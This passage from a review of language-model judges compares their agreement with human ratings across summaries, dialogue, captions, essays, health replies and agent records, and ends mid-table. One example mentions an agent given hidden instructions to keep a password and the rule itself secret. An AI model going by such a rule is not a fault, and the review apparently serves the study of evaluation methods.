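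Most of these figures are higher than G-Eval's, but they do not show that judges improved, because the texts, the rubric and the statistic all changed. One weak summariser may also have made the test easier, since a judge's correlation with human ratings rises a lot if it just recognises very bad summaries. The English summaries by mT5, an older model, averaged 12% for faithfulness, while those by the other systems averaged between 78% and 89%.

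The human labels were also not fully independent of the judges. Annotators who checked for errors saw Llama 3.1 70B's arguments for and against each sentence, along with its tentative verdict. Llama still had the lowest correlations for faithfulness, so this does not seem to have favoured it much. But model assistance can influence labels. In an earlier dataset that gave annotators only one model's view, 95% of the wrong labels that Min and colleagues found matched the model's suggestion.

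### Dialogue

The 2023 results for dialogue vary widely between datasets. Lin and Chen ran LLM-Eval, with Claude v1.3 as the judge, on five datasets from the DSTC10 research competition. The average Spearman correlation was 0.378, and individual results ranged from 0.206 for content in one dataset to 0.521 for relevance in another. For ratings of whole conversations, the same judge's correlation was 0.714 on FED and 0.165 on data from the previous year's competition.

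Giving the judge a human-written reference reply raised its correlation with human judgements on some datasets and lowered it on others. On ConvAI2, where speakers play assigned characters, the correlation fell from 0.596 to 0.438, perhaps because a good reply in such a chat can have nothing in common with the reference.

On Topical-Chat, G-Eval's average correlation with human ratings was 0.588 using GPT-4 and 0.585 using GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 was clearly better on summaries. Liu and colleagues concluded that the benchmark was relatively easy. Noise in the human ratings could also have limited both correlations.

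Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, report "very high correlations" between human and model ratings of replies written in character. The model judges were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and the human raters were Traum and a master's student. The study used 20 dialogues with three replies each. One reply came from LAPDOG, a system that looks up short stories to add detail to its character, one from a baseline without stories, and one from the original human speaker.

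The correlations in the paper are moderate. Zhang and Traum calculated a Pearson correlation over the 20 replies from each of the three sources and averaged the results. These averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.54 between a person and a model, and the average between the two people was 0.44. A single correlation of 0.44 over only 20 replies has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.74.

Agreement looks much closer when the ratings are averaged by source. People gave the original replies 3.85, the baseline 2.83 and LAPDOG 2.45, while the models gave them 4.08, 2.60 and 2.40. These averages correlate at 0.99, but there are only three pairs of averages, and the difference between the baseline and LAPDOG was not statistically significant. The correlations of 0.29 to 0.54 are a better match for item-level results such as LLM-Eval's Pearson correlation of 0.51 on PersonaChat, but still an imperfect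 one, because the PersonaChat figure includes differences between systems and the 2026 figures do not.

Agreement between the models and people was thus fairly low, about the same as agreement between the two people. Zhang and Traum call the human and model evaluations statistically indistinguishable, but in one of their own tests, across 40 replies, the second rater agreed significantly more with the first rater (0.56) than with DeepSeek-R1 (0.31). People were also given a description of each score level that mentioned coherence and staying in character, while the models were asked only about "overall response quality".

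The study's criticism of word-overlap metrics has better support, because the average correlations between three such metrics and the human ratings were only between −0.01 and 0.19.

### Captions

A judge can compare a caption with the image, with captions written by people, or with both, and its correlation with human judgement means something different in each case.

*CLAIR* (Chan, Petryk and colleagues, 2023) used judges that saw only text. With no rubric, the judges rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that a caption described the same image as a set of human-written captions. A high correlation with human ratings therefore means that similarity to these references is a good substitute for quality.

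Scoring a caption against reference captions can fail when the caption includes a true detail that the references leave out. One photo shows a surfer dressed in black, but the references mention only the colour of the surfboard. CLAIR gave a caption that mentioned the black clothing 0.2 out of 1, while FLEUR (Lee, Park and Kang, 2024) gave it 0.80. FLEUR's judge, LLaVA 1.5 13B, receives the image, so FLEUR's correlation with human judgement also depends on how accurately the model recognises what the image shows.

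The published results for CLAIR and FLEUR on Flickr8k-Expert, a set of photos and captions with expert ratings, are not directly comparable because the two papers calculated Kendall's tau differently. CLAIR with GPT-3.5 had a tau of 0.616, and FLEUR had 0.530. When Lee, Park and Kang recalculated CLAIR's tau with the method they used for FLEUR, it fell to 0.483. The CLAIR paper's figure for agreement between people, 0.736, may not be comparable with FLEUR's results either.

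CLAIR also shows how much averaging scores by system can raise a correlation. On captions from MS-COCO, a large image collection, the average score of three judges (GPT-3.5, Claude Instant and PaLM) had a tau of 0.374 with human ratings of single captions. For ranking five captioning systems, tau was a perfect 1.000. But five systems make only ten pairs, and the word-overlap metric BLEU-4 ordered nine of them correctly despite a tau of 0.215 on single captions.

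Newer captioning models write whole paragraphs. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) first asked annotators to rate such captions from 1 to 5, but the ratings were inconsistent because most captions covered the main content. They then asked annotators to compare captions in pairs, and collected 6,522 votes on captions by 14 models and by people. Annotators looked for precision and informativeness and penalised invented details. The model judges received similar instructions.

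| Evaluator | What it uses | Agreement with votes, all pairs | Agreement, most similar models | Ranking of models (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | Image | 68.3% | 62.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | Image | 62.8% | 55.7% | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o | Image and reference | 62.7% | 56.0% | 0.943 |
| Length rule | Number of words | 58.5% | 52.1% | 0.710 |
| FLEUR | Image | 45.8% | 41.4% | 0.393 |

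FLEUR did worse than a rule that always picks the longer caption. GPT-4o beat that rule by only about four percentage points on individual pairs but was much better at ranking models. The length rule repeatedly favours the same wordy models, so its mistakes do not cancel out. Adding a reference caption made almost no difference to GPT-4o on individual pairs and slightly improved its ranking of models.

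Ji and colleagues found higher agreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and people in their 2026 check, but the result is not directly comparable, because labels that two annotators settle on together are probably easier to match than a single vote.

Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *PoSh*, returned to using written references to evaluate descriptions of artworks. PoSh converts a generated description and an expert's description into scene graphs, which list the objects in each text with their attributes and relations. An open-weight language model then checks whether each item in one graph appears in the other text. PoSh counts items found only in the generated description as mistakes and items found only in the expert's as omissions.

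This method can catch errors that word matching would miss. In one painting, a man on the right pours water over a figure in the centre. One description names the right action but attributes it to the central figure.

For the test data, 24 art history students judged four model-written descriptions of each of 100 artworks. They made 600 overall comparisons and marked individual errors and omissions in 300 of the descriptions. PoSh's Spearman correlation with their judgements was 0.05 higher than the best open-weight alternative's, and PoSh also did better than GPT-4o.

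PoSh does not take the artwork as input, so its correlation shows how well the expert's text can substitute for the artwork. The students who marked individual errors saw the artwork but also read the expert's text before each generated description. Both PoSh and the students used this text, which probably raises the correlation. Ananthram and colleagues prefer references partly because a judge given the image may make the same mistakes as the model that described it.

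### What a correlation can hide

Old benchmarks may be in a judge's training data. SummEval's summaries and ratings, for example, have been public since 2020, so a newer judge's scores may partly reflect memorisation. None of these studies measured that effect, but Shen and colleagues' results show that training on related text can raise a metric's correlation with human ratings. BARTScore, a 2021 metric based on a small language model, had a correlation of 0.381 with the coherence ratings. A version trained on news summaries from the same collection as SummEval's reached 0.461, above GPT-4's 0.427.

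Cheng and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing photos newer than most of their models' training data. Tests of models trained since then still carry the risk, so they need new texts and ratings.

Correlations also don't measure differences in how strictly people and judges score. When ChatGPT gave a reason before its score, its average scores were well below the experts' on all four criteria. In some cases it penalised the wrong thing, such as repetition when scoring consistency. Its averages were mostly closer to the experts' when it chose from a list of score levels with descriptions, but its correlation for consistency fell from 0.423 to 0.343.

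Combining scores from good and bad systems can inflate a correlation. Suppose a person and a language-model judge each score four summaries from a weak system and four from a strong one. If both give the strong system's summaries higher scores, their scores can correlate highly across all eight summaries even if they disagree about which of each system's summaries are better.

| | Person's scores | Judge's scores |
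|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| Strong system | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 4, 5 |

The correlation is 0.90 across all eight summaries but 0 within each system. The judge identifies the better system but not the better summaries within each system. Differences between systems can also raise a correlation calculated within each article, as in the G-Eval study, because each article has summaries from both weak and strong systems. Calculating the correlation within each system removes this effect.

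Two sets of scores can also correlate because both depend on something else, such as length. If human scores and judge scores each have a Pearson correlation of 0.7 with length, they will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 even if nothing else connects them. A partial correlation estimates what remains after accounting for length:

$$r_{JH \cdot L} = \frac{r_{JH} - r_{JL}\,r_{HL}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{JL}^2)(1 - r_{HL}^2)}}$$

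Here $J$ is the judge's score, $H$ the human score and $L$ the length. If $J$ and $H$ correlate at 0.60 in this example, the partial correlation is 0.22. Controlling for length can overcorrect, since a longer caption may be better because it includes more detail.

A reference text can have the same effect as length. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) discusses a dataset whose raters scored summaries by comparing them with a reference. ROUGE correlated well with these ratings because it also rewards similarity to the reference. On SummEval, whose raters did not compare summaries with references, ROUGE-1's average correlation was only 0.176.

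Finally, a good correlation on older texts does not show how a judge scores text from newer models. Liu and colleagues compared news summaries by GPT-3.5 with those by freelance writers. G-Eval gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores even when people preferred the writers' versions, although the human annotators barely agreed (alpha of 0.07). Min and colleagues found in 2025 that such preferences differ between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower.

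## The same judges compared across many tasks

A judge that agrees with people on news summaries may disagree with them on essays. Comparing separate papers rarely shows whether it does, because they usually differ in model, prompt, statistic and grouping of texts as well as task. If researchers run the same judges on several tasks under one protocol, differences in agreement between tasks must come mainly from the texts, the criteria or the human raters.

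In 2025, Bavaresco and colleagues applied this approach to 20 evaluation tasks in JUDGE-BENCH, a collection that includes both USR dialogue sets. They found that judges' reliability varied with which quality was being rated and with the human raters' expertise. For graded ratings, JUDGE-BENCH measures agreement by correlation, which doesn't detect when a judge is stricter or more lenient than people by a constant amount. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) also counted how often a judge gave exactly the same score as people. They ran most of their study in September 2026.

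### Nine panels, one protocol

Rao and Callison-Burch collected 5,003 cases from seven public benchmarks with human ratings. Each case pairs one text with one criterion. They sorted the cases into nine panels, two of which contain only yes-or-no criteria:

- **RiceChem:** students' chemistry answers, which a teaching assistant marked.
- **HealthBench:** chatbot replies about health, which physicians marked.

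On the other seven panels, most criteria have three to five levels. These panels cover essays by English learners (ELLIPSE), single replies and whole conversations from FED, assistant replies (HelpSteer2), long answers to questions from Reddit (LFQA), and replies from USR's two sources, Topical-Chat and PersonaChat.

Three language-model judges from their vendors' faster, cheaper ranges scored every case: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, scored the same cases. A decision model works like a classifier, returning a probability for each permitted answer and no explanation. Every judge received the same criterion texts, without examples.

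The human label for a graded case is the raters' average, rounded to the nearest level. To measure human-human agreement, Rao and Callison-Burch compared each rater with the rounded average of the others, which they call the rater reference. The table shows this agreement beside the judges' results. The last three columns give quadratic-weighted kappas, with the three language models and Jev as judges.

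| Panel | Raters per text | Language models, exact match | One rater, exact match | Judges with one another | Judges with human label | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 2 trained raters | 14–30% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single replies (FED) | 5 crowd workers | 58–61% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole conversations (FED) | 5 crowd workers | 47–57% | 65% | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
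| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 3 annotators | 39–55% | – | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 3 crowd workers | 65–72% | 55% | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies (USR, Topical-Chat) | 3 researchers | 59–66% | 62% | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies (USR, PersonaChat) | 3 researchers | 58–61% | 73% | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The ranking of the language models was fairly consistent across the graded panels. Gemini had or tied for the most exact matches on every panel except LFQA. The gap between Gemini and a single human rater was not consistent. Gemini was 22 points below a single rater on essays and 12 points above on long answers. The gap differed even between the two USR panels, which share their criteria and both had dialogue researchers as raters. Gemini was 4 points above a single rater on Topical-Chat and 12 points below on PersonaChat.

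The decision models did about as well as the language models and cost much less. Jev was significantly more accurate in 4 of its 27 comparisons with a language model and significantly less accurate in another 4. Some of the other 19 were too uncertain to show that the judges were equally good. The Decider was ahead in 8 comparisons and behind in 5. Jev's verdicts on all nine panels cost about 6 cents, compared with \$1.84 for Luna and \$20.59 for Gemini.

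### Closer to one another than to people

On all seven graded panels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. This could happen even if the judges shared no fault, because labels based on a few ratings contain random error, which lowers every judge's agreement with them. For six of the panels, one rater's kappa with the other raters is also available, and on four of those the judges' kappa with the label was higher. This comparison slightly favours the judges, because the label averages one more rating than the figure each rater is compared with. The essays are the clear exception, with a kappa of 0.18 for the judges and 0.50 for a rater.

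All three language models and Jev also gave lower average scores than the human raters on every graded panel except Topical-Chat. The gap was largest on essays, where their averages were between 0.77 and 1.28 levels below the human labels on a five-level scale. About 0.23 of a level of this gap comes from the study's rounding up of labels that fell halfway between two levels, as nearly half of the essay labels did. Levels 4 and 5 made up 36% of the human essay labels, but no more than about 4% of any language model's essay scores.

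Adding one level to every essay score would have raised the language models' exact matches from 14–30% to 47–60%. The judges were therefore much better at ranking the essays than at giving them the right level. Jev's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.481 with the raters' average, almost the same as the 0.483 between one rater and the other. From the correlations alone, a reader could have concluded that Jev was as good as a trained essay rater, although Jev gave the right level only 13% of the time.

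Different judges also made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each graded panel, 84 in total. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these cases (96%).

Some repetition would happen even if the errors were independent, because judges that score low will often choose the same low level. To estimate how much, the study measured how often each language model gave that wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label, which gave an expected rate of 50%. The language models repeated 87% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%. The pattern persisted when the language models reasoned for longer, when they judged a whole rubric at once, and when more expensive models replaced them.

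Some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 came from panels with several raters, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those 72. If people are split over a reply and four models all choose the less common answer, the models are not clearly wrong.

Shared errors limit the benefit of a second judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that keeps Jev's confident verdicts and sends the rest to a language model. With the three original language models, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. Letting several judges vote didn't reliably improve results either. Agreement among three judges is therefore weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

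### Possible causes

One explanation is that the raters followed conventions that the criterion texts left out. Rao and Callison-Burch identified these conventions by examining the judges' errors, so they present the idea as exploratory.

Essay grammar is the best example. The five levels differ mainly in whether a text has errors "throughout" or has "many", "some", "minimal" or "few or no" errors. The raters had trained on essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, so they presumably knew how many errors counted as "some" for that group, while the language models had only the wording of the levels. On grammar, the models matched the label in 2% to 19% of cases, compared with 50% for one rater. They did much better on cohesion, where the levels mention things a reader can point to, such as linking words. They matched 36% to 45% of the cohesion labels, and one rater matched 45%.

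The study's wording may have widened the gap. Its criteria described level 5 as "native-like facility", a phrase the original rubric used only for the top overall score. A judge that compares a learner's grammar with a native speaker's will score it low.

Raters may also have judged replies relative to others in the same collection. Both USR panels define "engaging" in the same words, but raters gave the top level in 59% of ratings on PersonaChat and 35% on Topical-Chat. The three language models and Jev scored replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low on PersonaChat and at most 0.31 too low on Topical-Chat.

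In other cases, the human label contradicts the criterion. Three of the Topical-Chat conversations came with no fact to use, but most raters marked each of the 18 replies to them as using the fact well. Each language model rejected 12 or 13 of these replies. On LFQA, two of three raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it said that an SD card needs no power supply. The judges rated it "partially accurate", which fits the written definition better. HelpSteer2's correctness labels correlate at 0.94 with its helpfulness labels, which suggests a halo effect among the annotators. A judge that applied the correctness criterion exactly as written would agree less with these labels.

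The Decider's results complicate this explanation. It received the same essay criteria without examples, and in one of its two scoring modes it matched 51.0% of the labels, compared with 51.4% for one rater. Its published list of training sources doesn't explain this result. The list does include HelpSteer2's labels, which makes the Decider's good results on that panel less surprising.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest several other causes, including overly literal reading, similar training data and a reluctance to give top scores, but their data cannot separate them. The results show that agreement with human labels partly measures whether a judge reproduces the raters' habits, which a developer may not want.

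### Baselines that never read the answer

Exact matches can overstate a judge's understanding, so Rao and Callison-Burch added two baselines that don't use the text.

On HelpSteer2, a baseline that gives every reply the most common level for each criterion matched 60% of the labels, more than any of the three language models. On LFQA, a baseline that uses only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched 68%, and no judge in the study did significantly better or worse. A judge could therefore score well on LFQA by recognising ChatGPT's style, without checking any facts.

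Both baselines had an advantage because the study fitted them to the same labels it tested them on. They still look much weaker when measured by kappa. A constant answer has a kappa of 0, and the LFQA baseline reached 0.28, compared with 0.43 to 0.51 for the language models. The judges picked up differences that the baselines missed, but counting exact matches hid this because so many labels were at the same level.

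### One judge on three creative tasks

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) studied how people's expectations affect their use of chatbots. They asked 162 people to recreate a target image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms, each with a chatbot's help. GPT-5 scored the results of all three tasks from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, using a separate rubric for each task, and the researchers averaged the scores from three runs.

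Human raters also scored some of the work, and Morabito and colleagues report that GPT-5's scores correlated with the raters' scores about as strongly as the raters' scores correlated with one another. Matching human agreement is a demanding standard for the image task, where everyone can compare the result with the target, but probably an easy one for acronyms, because people may barely agree on what is funny.

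One of the study's main findings was that telling people their chatbot was better or worse than it really was did not change the quality of their work. Noisy scores could hide a small effect, but these scores contained some signal, because people who worked with more capable chatbots scored higher.

### Checklists with a label for every item

Some datasets have a reference label for each yes-or-no item, so researchers can check a judge's individual verdicts instead of its total score.

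In HealthBench, two to five physicians decided whether a reply met each of 34 "consensus" items, a physician-validated subset of the benchmark's criteria. On 406 of these cases, Luna matched the physicians' majority 70% of the time (kappa 0.42), DeepSeek 76% (0.53) and Gemini 80% (0.59). Luna was much stricter than the physicians and rejected 40% of the cases they had accepted, while Gemini's mistakes were evenly balanced between strictness and leniency. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, HealthBench's developers also refined the criteria for their own grading model, which may make them easier for other models to apply too.

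These results are hard to compare with agreement between physicians because the sample excluded ties. When two physicians disagree, there is no majority, so every remaining case with two physicians is unanimous. This is why one physician matched the others 98% of the time across all 406 cases, even though physicians split on more than a fifth of cases in the full HealthBench data. On the 50 cases with at least three physicians, one physician matched the majority of the others 87% of the time. Jev and the language models matched that majority 73% to 84% of the time, and the Decider about 90%. None of these differences from the physicians was statistically significant.

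*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a larger test built from the work of AI agents. It has 1,615 items about research reports and 843 about coding sessions. The coding records average about 49,000 tokens (word fragments), and the reports about 7,000. In one example, the agent has hidden instructions to protect passwords and never mention that rule. It refuses to reveal a password but explains that a rule forbids it. The judge wrongly concludes that the agent avoided exposing its hidden instructions.

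Two groups of people labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.81, then resolved their disagreements. The table scores judges against these final labels by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied items and on unsatisfied ones. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Evaluator | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
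| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.3% | 70.8% |

The best judges did almost as well as the human annotators, but the comparison favours the annotators because the final labels were based on their original ones. Results on reports did not reliably predict results on coding. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was about two points behind GPT-5.4 on reports but almost 19 points behind on coding. One likely reason is that the coding records are long, and a judge may have to check every tool the agent used.

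These high scores also depend on which items Peng and colleagues kept. They removed items that asked for personal preference, needed outside information or combined several conditions. Only about 6% of the original items were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so most were already quite specific.

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 3,486 items about whether a response followed its instructions. Models produced the labels. Four judges first checked each response against its full list of items, and the researchers discarded every item on which all four agreed. The same judges then reconsidered the disputed items one at a time, and those they now agreed on formed an "easy" set. Two stronger models reviewed the judges' arguments about the rest, and the items on which those two agreed formed a "hard" set. People checked a sample of 160 items and agreed with 85% of the labels (kappa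 of 0.70).

GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84% on the easy set and 56% on the hard one. OpenAI's o3 did best on the hard set with 85%, but it was also one of the two models that had decided the labels.

The method cannot reveal the shared errors that Rao and Callison-Burch found. If all four judges make the same mistake in the first round, the method drops the item, and if they make it in the second, the mistake becomes the label. Such wrong labels may be uncommon for this kind of item. In a separate set of 506 items that people had labelled, the four judges' unanimous verdicts were right 96.6% of the time. Whether a response follows instructions may be easier to verify than qualities such as depth or interest.

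### Judges stricter than experts

Agreement was much lower when the items concerned the quality of research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), 25 machine-learning experts assessed plans for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. One language model wrote the plans, and another extracted ten rubric items per goal from a published paper. One item, for a system that improves software documentation, required the process to be fully automated.

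GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same items. Each judge agreed with the experts' majority 89% to 98% of the time when the majority said a plan failed an item, but only 22% to 49% of the time when it said the plan satisfied the item. For plans from the trained model, the published rates imply that the experts accepted about 84% of items and that a majority of the three judges accepted about 30%.

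The judges' instructions explain at least part of this gap. The judges had to reject an item if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, for example by being vague, poorly justified or needlessly expensive. The experts usually accepted an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. Goel and colleagues also attribute the difference to how the judges and experts treated partial success.

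This strictness matters less for choosing between two plans than for deciding whether a plan is good enough to carry out. When asked directly which plan was better overall, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of experts 75% of the time and Gemini 74%, but Claude only 50%.

### Do yes-or-no items transfer better?

The percentages of labels matched on yes-or-no and graded items are not comparable, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five. In the nine-panel study, the language models matched 70% to 80% of labels on the two yes-or-no panels and 14% to 72% on the graded panels.

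The comparison is fairer on the Topical-Chat panel because the same researchers rated the same replies on both kinds of criteria. On the three graded criteria, the language models did about as well as a single human rater (59–66% against 62%). On the two yes-or-no criteria, the models matched 76–78% of labels, while a single rater matched 90%, so the yes-or-no format did not bring the models closer to human performance here. However, the 90% is somewhat inflated because the calculation skips cases where the other two raters disagreed.

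Agreement seems to depend more on how easily a reader can check a criterion than on how many levels it has. The judges did well on RuVerBench's specific yes-or-no items but poorly on those for research plans, where kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.25. Agreement varied just as much on graded criteria. On HelpSteer2, where every criterion has five levels, the language models and Jev had kappas of 0.58 to 0.69 for verbosity (how much detail a reply contains), but no more than 0.33 for any other quality.

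None of these studies tested the same requirement both as a yes-or-no item and on a scale, so they can't isolate the effect of the format. Peng and colleagues chose yes-or-no items because scales need more design work and more subjective calibration. But a yes-or-no item also needs a threshold for how fully a plan must meet the requirement to pass. An expert and a judge who both think a plan only partly meets a requirement may give opposite verdicts, whereas on a five-level scale they might have given it a 3 and a 4.

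## Experiments that change the rubric

Experiments can measure how much a judge's agreement with people depends on the rubric's wording. Researchers keep the texts, the human labels and the judge model fixed, give the judge two or more versions of the rubric, and compare how well each set of scores matches the labels. Any difference beyond random variation must come from the rubric. Most correlation studies cannot measure this effect because they test only one version.

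In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) predicted judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text, without the response. This gives some reason to expect that changing a rubric's wording would change the verdicts, but it could also be that some criteria are harder to meet. An experiment is needed to separate these two explanations.

The design is limited because the human raters worked from a particular set of instructions. A clearer rubric can lower a judge's agreement with them if it differs from how they understood the old rubric.

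### How much detail a judge needs

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) is an early test, and its judges are now outdated. It used eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria, from fluency to the element of surprise in a story. The shortest prompt was only a request to rate the quality of the text from 1 to 5. The next added the name of the criterion, such as "logicality", and the longest added a definition and usually a description of each level. For example, a story at level 1 for logicality is "full of absurd things". The table shows the average Pearson correlation with human ratings.

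| Judge | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion helped five of the six judges. Adding the full rubric made almost no difference to the two OpenAI models, lowered Phi-3's correlation, and clearly helped only the two smallest models. Murugadoss and colleagues report that detailed rubrics produced an overall gain of at most 4%.

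The gain also depended on the task. Giving judges the full rubric instead of only the criterion's name raised their average correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on one set of stories and from 0.349 to 0.392 on step-by-step reasoning. On SummEval it rose only from 0.369 to 0.376, and on Topical-Chat it stayed at 0.426. Models have probably learned what people usually mean by fluency or coherence, and need more help with less common criteria.

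Examples can help where descriptions do not. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on student essays from three assignments and on 250 chatbot responses to instructions. The essays had human scores on four or five criteria per assignment, 13 in total. Experts had answered yes-or-no questions about whether each chatbot response followed its instruction.

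One version of the rubric added three scored examples (good, average and poor) and any available background. On essays, this raised Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's scores and the human scores on all 13 criteria. The largest gain was for conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) on the first assignment, from 0.362 to 0.472. Llama's tau rose significantly on two criteria and fell significantly on three. On the chatbot responses, the examples barely changed GPT-4o's tau (0.464 to 0.471) and slightly lowered Llama's (0.445 to 0.426).

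The examples may explain the difference between tasks. The sample essays answered the same assignment as the essay being scored, but the sample responses followed different instructions and were paired with different questions. The edited rubric added examples and background together, so the study does not show which of them helped GPT-4o.

### Scoring criteria together or separately

A judge can answer all the rubric's questions in one call or each question in its own call. On the chatbot responses, this choice mattered far more than the examples did. GPT-4o's tau was 0.464 with separate calls and 0.167 with a single call. Llama's fell from 0.445 to 0.166. In a single call, the judges answered "yes" to nearly every question, so their scores hardly distinguished good responses from bad ones.

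The effect was smaller and less regular on essays. Separate calls gave Llama a significantly higher tau on 11 of the 13 criteria and a significantly lower tau on none. They gave GPT-4o a significantly higher tau on six criteria and a significantly lower tau on four. One drawback of separate calls is that each prompt omits the other criteria, and including them may help the judge distinguish between criteria.

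Pan and colleagues also found separate judgements more accurate on their instruction-following items, but results from other tasks are mixed. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared a single rubric with a method that checks one required item per call and adds up the results. On 48 answers to specialist biology questions, checking items separately reduced the average error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 26% to 16% of the scale, but slightly increased the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the two largest judges. On records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a company's software, it increased the error of all five judges.

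Both studies found an advantage for separate calls on instruction following, and it seems larger for weaker judges. The advantage does not hold for every task, so a small comparison is worth running before paying for twenty calls per text.

### One overall score or several

Huynh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from breaking "quality" into separate criteria. On the chatbot responses, GPT-4o's overall ratings had a tau of 0.536 with the experts' overall ratings, higher than the 0.464 for its answers to separate questions. On the first essay assignment, GPT-4o did better on four of five criteria, scored jointly, than on the overall score. On the other two assignments, it did better on the overall score than on six of the eight criteria.

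These comparisons are less controlled than the ones above because the human labels change along with the rubric. The model's overall scores are compared with people's overall scores, and its criterion scores with people's criterion scores. Tau may be lower for "conventions" than for overall quality only because people score conventions less consistently.

Huynh and colleagues suggest that the benefit of dividing a rubric depends on its complexity, meaning how many things a rater must weigh at once, how closely the level descriptions depend on one another, and how much ambiguity the rubric leaves. The overall rubric for the first assignment was the most complex, so dividing it would help most. Llama's results do not fit this explanation, because its tau was higher for the overall score than for any jointly scored criterion on all three assignments, including the first.

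The rule for combining criterion scores also affects how closely they match an overall score. For the chatbot responses, Huynh and colleagues used the share of "yes" answers, which gives every question equal weight. Even the experts' own share of "yes" answers had a tau of only 0.534 with their overall ratings. For essays, the rule was Pareto dominance, under which one essay beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion. A judge's probability-weighted scores almost never tie exactly, so a tiny deficit on one criterion can stop an essay from beating another that it leads by a wide margin on the rest. A low correlation between criterion scores and an overall score may therefore be due more to the rule than to the judge.

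### Clarifying what judges disagree about

If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous. A developer could find such criteria without any human labels and rewrite them, which might bring the judges' scores closer to people's. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this idea in October 2026 with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

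Claude Opus 5.5 was also the editor. It split the rubrics for SummEval and the Topical-Chat part of USR into short clauses. The 34 HealthBench criteria served as clauses unchanged, bringing the total to 75. The judges applied every clause to a development sample of one fifth of the articles and conversations. For each rubric, the procedure selected the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, up to five but never more than half of the rubric's clauses. The editor rewrote each selected clause after reading the disputed texts and the judges' reasons. If the judges had been unanimous about some texts, the new clause could include up to two pairs of passing and failing examples.

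The judges then scored the remaining texts under six conditions:

- **Original:** the instructions written for the human raters.
- **Published method:** G-Eval's prompts for SummEval, similar prompts for USR, and the official HealthBench prompt.
- **Rewrite:** one general revision by the editor, which did not know where the judges disagreed.
- **List:** the original rubric split into clauses.
- **Disputed clauses edited:** the list after the procedure described above.
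- **Other clauses edited:** the list with the same number of edits, made in the same way, to randomly chosen clauses that the procedure had not selected.

The last condition is a control, needed because adding examples or context to a rubric can raise agreement wherever the additions go. An improvement over the original rubric would therefore not show that choosing the disputed clauses had helped. The control had examples on 16 of its 23 edited clauses, compared with 12 of 23 for the disputed ones.

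In the table, alpha measures agreement among the five judges. The human columns show how well the judges' combined scores match the human labels, using Kendall's tau for SummEval, Spearman's correlation for USR and macro F1 for HealthBench. Macro F1 averages how accurately the judges identify met and unmet criteria, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Rubric | SummEval alpha | SummEval human | HealthBench alpha | HealthBench human | USR alpha | USR human |
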